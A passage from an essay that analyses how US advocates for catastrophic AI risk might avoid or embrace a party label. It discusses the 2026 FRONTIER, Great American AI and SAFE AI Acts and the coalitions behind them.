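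Researchers would need about 1,900 Republicans in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference. The estimate of λ would still be imprecise, because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Researchers would also have to question people again after politicians had responded to the message, since Republican support for the Green New Deal fell sharply in the months when party leaders began to fight over it.

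## Whether advocates can avoid a party label, and whether they should

Advocates who worry about catastrophic AI risk have to decide how to talk about it before anyone has measured spillover. They can keep the risk apart from other political causes, give each party its own reason to care, side with one party, or describe every harm accurately and ignore the labels. Which option looks best depends partly on where one thinks party labels come from.

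### Keeping the risk apart

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay written before the 2026 midterms, describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. Between television appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how worried she is about the asteroid and start to see the asteroid as one more political cause.

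Advocates who want governments to license AI developers and sign treaties cannot avoid politics, and the essay does not ask them to. It calls such demands "load-bearing" and distinguishes them from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organizations take positions only on AI, and that people be quieter about other causes the more public their role is.

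Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, apply similar advice to the harms AI already causes. They think one of the most likely ways for catastrophic risk to become partisan is through association with research on biased algorithms. But attacking that research would also mean taking a side, so they recommend neither allying with the researchers nor competing with them for attention. They also want to keep any one group from becoming the public face of AI safety. For example, a research center could brief both conservative and liberal journalists before publishing a report.

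Advocates who want to avoid a party label take the ozone layer as their model, where the evidence of damage was clear and industry helped design the solution. They see a warning in gun control, which experts discussed mainly as a matter of crime and public safety until the National Rifle Association turned to defending gun rights in 1977. If one party came to oppose AI precautions on principle, any precaution would last only until that party won an election.

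This approach assumes that advocates create much of the label themselves, through their allies and their other opinions. Banda's experiment partly supports this, since people inferred a candidate's politics from the topics the candidate raised. But an advocate who never mentions zoning or biased software still has to propose a remedy, and "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing, as the essay admits. It also admits that climate campaigners' universal message did not protect them. Staying silent on other causes can remove some reasons for distrust, but it would not have stopped Trump from calling AI risk a Democratic hoax.

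Avoiding a party label also makes it harder to build a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a successful movement would have to make very simple claims and draw on feelings people already have about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies. Advocates who refuse to do this will depend more on experts and legislators.

### A reason for each side

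The same essay recommends recruiting champions on the left and the right, and giving each side its own reason to care. This assumes that voters follow party leaders in deciding which party an issue belongs to. If trusted Republicans and Democrats both give the warning, supporters of either party will find it harder to dismiss.

Leicht also argues in *The Flood* that a bill that has to pass a divided government and win 60 votes in the Senate needs supporters who can each explain it to their own constituents, so the case for AI safety must be available "in all languages". Leicht thinks a movement run by a few similar organizations is easy to caricature. A national security hawk who wants AI companies to guard their models better does not fit that caricature.

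Bills with sponsors from both parties are fairly common. Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had four Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors by April 2026 (Reason, *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, 2026). A Democrat and a Republican also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

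People who worry about AI for opposed reasons may want conflicting policies. A nationalist might fear Silicon Valley's power as much as a socialist does. But if he also wants the United States to leave the United Nations, he is unlikely to support a treaty with China that limits the computing power used for AI.

### The FRONTIER Act as a test

A bill that changed twice in 2026 shows how far people can support the same legislation for opposed reasons. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, with measures for workers and a study of censorship, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). It would also have barred states for three years from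 regulating the development of AI models.

The sponsors gave different reasons for the draft. Trahan spoke of threats to safety and the workforce, while Republican Erin Houchin warned against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

The draft included something for several camps but still drew opposition. Hendrix reported that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, among them Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the draft's safety rules and linked its limit on state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

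Leicht, who liked the draft, blames the breadth of the alliance that defeated a ban on state AI laws in 2025. It included labor unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Its members could oppose a bill together, but most would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve help with certain weapons, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping control. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, pass yearly audits and report serious incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model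 that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not add their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for these risks, but they would keep their laws protecting minors and their general laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, for different reasons. Republican Scott Franklin liked that it spared small companies "unnecessary federal red tape", and fellow Republican Erin Houchin said that guardrails would help the country stay ahead of its adversaries. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was only a first step (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

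This agreement weakened after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan released a revised outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

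The sponsors' conflicting reasons for backing the bill help explain the split. Letting states pass stricter laws would help supporters who wanted to protect the public, but would undo much of the benefit for those who wanted to spare companies from fifty sets of rules. Yet Trahan herself had praised "a single, clear national standard" in July. The election had since given Democrats less need to compromise, which may matter more than the sponsors' reasons.

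A second bill suggests that some Republican arguments do support stricter state laws. Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, while Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The same clause serves both Jacobs's aim of stronger rules and Maloy's aim of keeping power with her state.

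The SAFE AI Act is also the strictest of the three leading bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would put government testers inside AI companies and could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. In early December it was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. This shows that a balanced coalition for strong rules is possible, but because the bill had just one Republican sponsor, it doesn't show that such a coalition could pass a law.

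The safety groups that rejected the June draft can also claim some success. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, so waiting led to better proposed terms, though it had not produced a federal law.

### Taking a side

Other effective altruists think it is hopeless to keep the issue out of party politics. They argue that if AI will change almost every part of society, the parties will fight over it however carefully advocates word their case. In their view, AI's promoters have already allied with the right, so opposition will settle on the left, where people distrust big business and favor regulation. If those who worry about catastrophe stay away, others will lead that opposition, and they may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

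On this account, industries and existing coalitions create party labels, and advocates can only decide how to respond. Some supporters consider organized labor the natural partner, because unions have far more members than any group devoted to AI risk and job losses would affect them directly. One person who replied to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* also blamed the movement's close ties to industry on its dislike of the left, arguing that people without a left-wing suspicion of commercial motives went to work for AI companies, which then raced one another.

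Party leaders' statements in the fall of 2026 fit this account fairly well, but the industry's alliance with the right is incomplete. The industry's largest political network funds candidates in both parties, and Hawley and Bannon attack the industry from the right. Technology executives and nationalists have also fought over visas for skilled foreign workers. Someone who accepts that the left will oppose AI could also draw the opposite conclusion, that advocates should spend their effort on the right, where opposition is less certain.

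The essay's writer answered that many people on the left do not believe AI is powerful. Someone who thinks AI is a scam has little reason to fear losing control of it, and may expect nothing worse than deepfakes and fraud. Others in the discussion pointed to left-wing writers who had mentioned extinction, but one person dismissed these passages as rhetorical flourishes in complaints about culture.

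This objection now fits some online critics better than left-wing politicians. In early December, Bernie Sanders said AI development should be considered a national emergency, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A more serious problem is that Democrats cannot make federal law alone, even after a very large victory. From January 2027, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting and every Democrat in favor, that would still require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

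### Describing each harm accurately

Advocates could also stop trying to manage labels. They would say how likely and how serious each harm is, work with anyone who shares a particular goal, and let others label them as they like. Some activists on the left prefer this because they do not want to pose as conservatives or make conservatives who join them pose as leftists.

This approach assumes that opponents and events create most labels, as Trump's "hoax" posts did, so advocates gain little by hiding a harm. Mentioning a harm only to some audiences can also damage trust. If a Republican senator learns that an advocate talks about racial bias only to Democrats, the senator may wonder what else the advocate has adjusted for the audience.

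Leaving out a real harm because of its party label also hurts the people who suffer it. Suppose a coalition stops mentioning hiring software that wrongly rejects older applicants, and this wins Republican votes for testing whether AI can help build weapons. The applicants would lose an ally, while everyone would share the benefit of the tests.

One defense of silence is that the benefit could be enormous. If silence made a catastrophe that would kill a million people 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would save 1,000 lives on average. Many people, perhaps including the applicants, would accept some unfair rejections for that. But the 0.1 is invented and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure, while the applicants' loss is much more certain. The same reasoning could also justify dropping almost any other cause, since even a tiny effect on a large enough catastrophe would outweigh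 it.

Removing people's protection against a harm is also morally different from not mentioning the harm. If an expert on biological weapons testifies about them without discussing hiring software, no job applicant is worse off. But a bill that cancels state laws can take away protections people already have. Sacha Haworth, who leads the Tech Oversight Project, said that the June draft "trades away" child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

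Haworth's charge was too broad, because the draft preserved generally applicable state laws, which would include ordinary civil rights laws. But it would have overridden some protections, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July version shows that a bill can concentrate on catastrophe with less harm to other people. After its sponsors narrowed the limit on state laws to catastrophic risk, the advocacy group Public Knowledge dropped its opposition and endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

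Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI law removed protections, including what EPIC called "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Removing them did not stop federal officials from criticizing the law.

An advocate who says only accurate things still has to choose which harms to emphasize. A ten-minute speech has room for two or three, and a speech about bias, inequality and corporate power will sound Democratic even if everything in it is true. An advocate who ignores this may take a side without intending to.

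### Which conditions favor which approach

| Approach | Who mainly creates labels, on this view | Conditions in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep apart | Advocates, through their allies and other opinions | Party leaders have not yet taken sides |
| Balance | Party leaders | Divided government |
| Take a side | Industries and existing party coalitions | The allied party controls the government |
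| Describe each harm accurately | Opponents and events | A long campaign with no vote approaching |

The federal government will be divided from January 2027, which favors balance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March 2026 framework, whose requests to Congress include protecting children, holding down electricity costs and preventing censorship. Daniels adds that Democrats may find it hard to do this and still convince their own constituents, the Associated Press reported.

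Taking a side is more promising in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and could pass AI laws there without Republican votes. But siding with the governing party does not guarantee success. In Utah, which Republicans control, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and, for some chatbots, plans to protect children. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The Trump administration then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but they did not treat the bill as disqualifying.

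A short deadline makes every approach harder. A reputation for accuracy takes years to build, and advocates who side with the Democrats would have to wait until at least January 2029 for a Democratic president. Balance is also slow, especially for a large package. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven smaller bills made from it cleared one committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply to companies until July 2028. Its emergency power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately. If the danger is only a year or two away, that power matters more than the rest of the bill, and a short bill containing little else might be the best use of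 scarce Republican votes.

Some advocates would rather extend the deadline. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to the Associated Press. But Congress would probably have to agree to the pause first, and in September Trump voters were almost evenly split on the idea.
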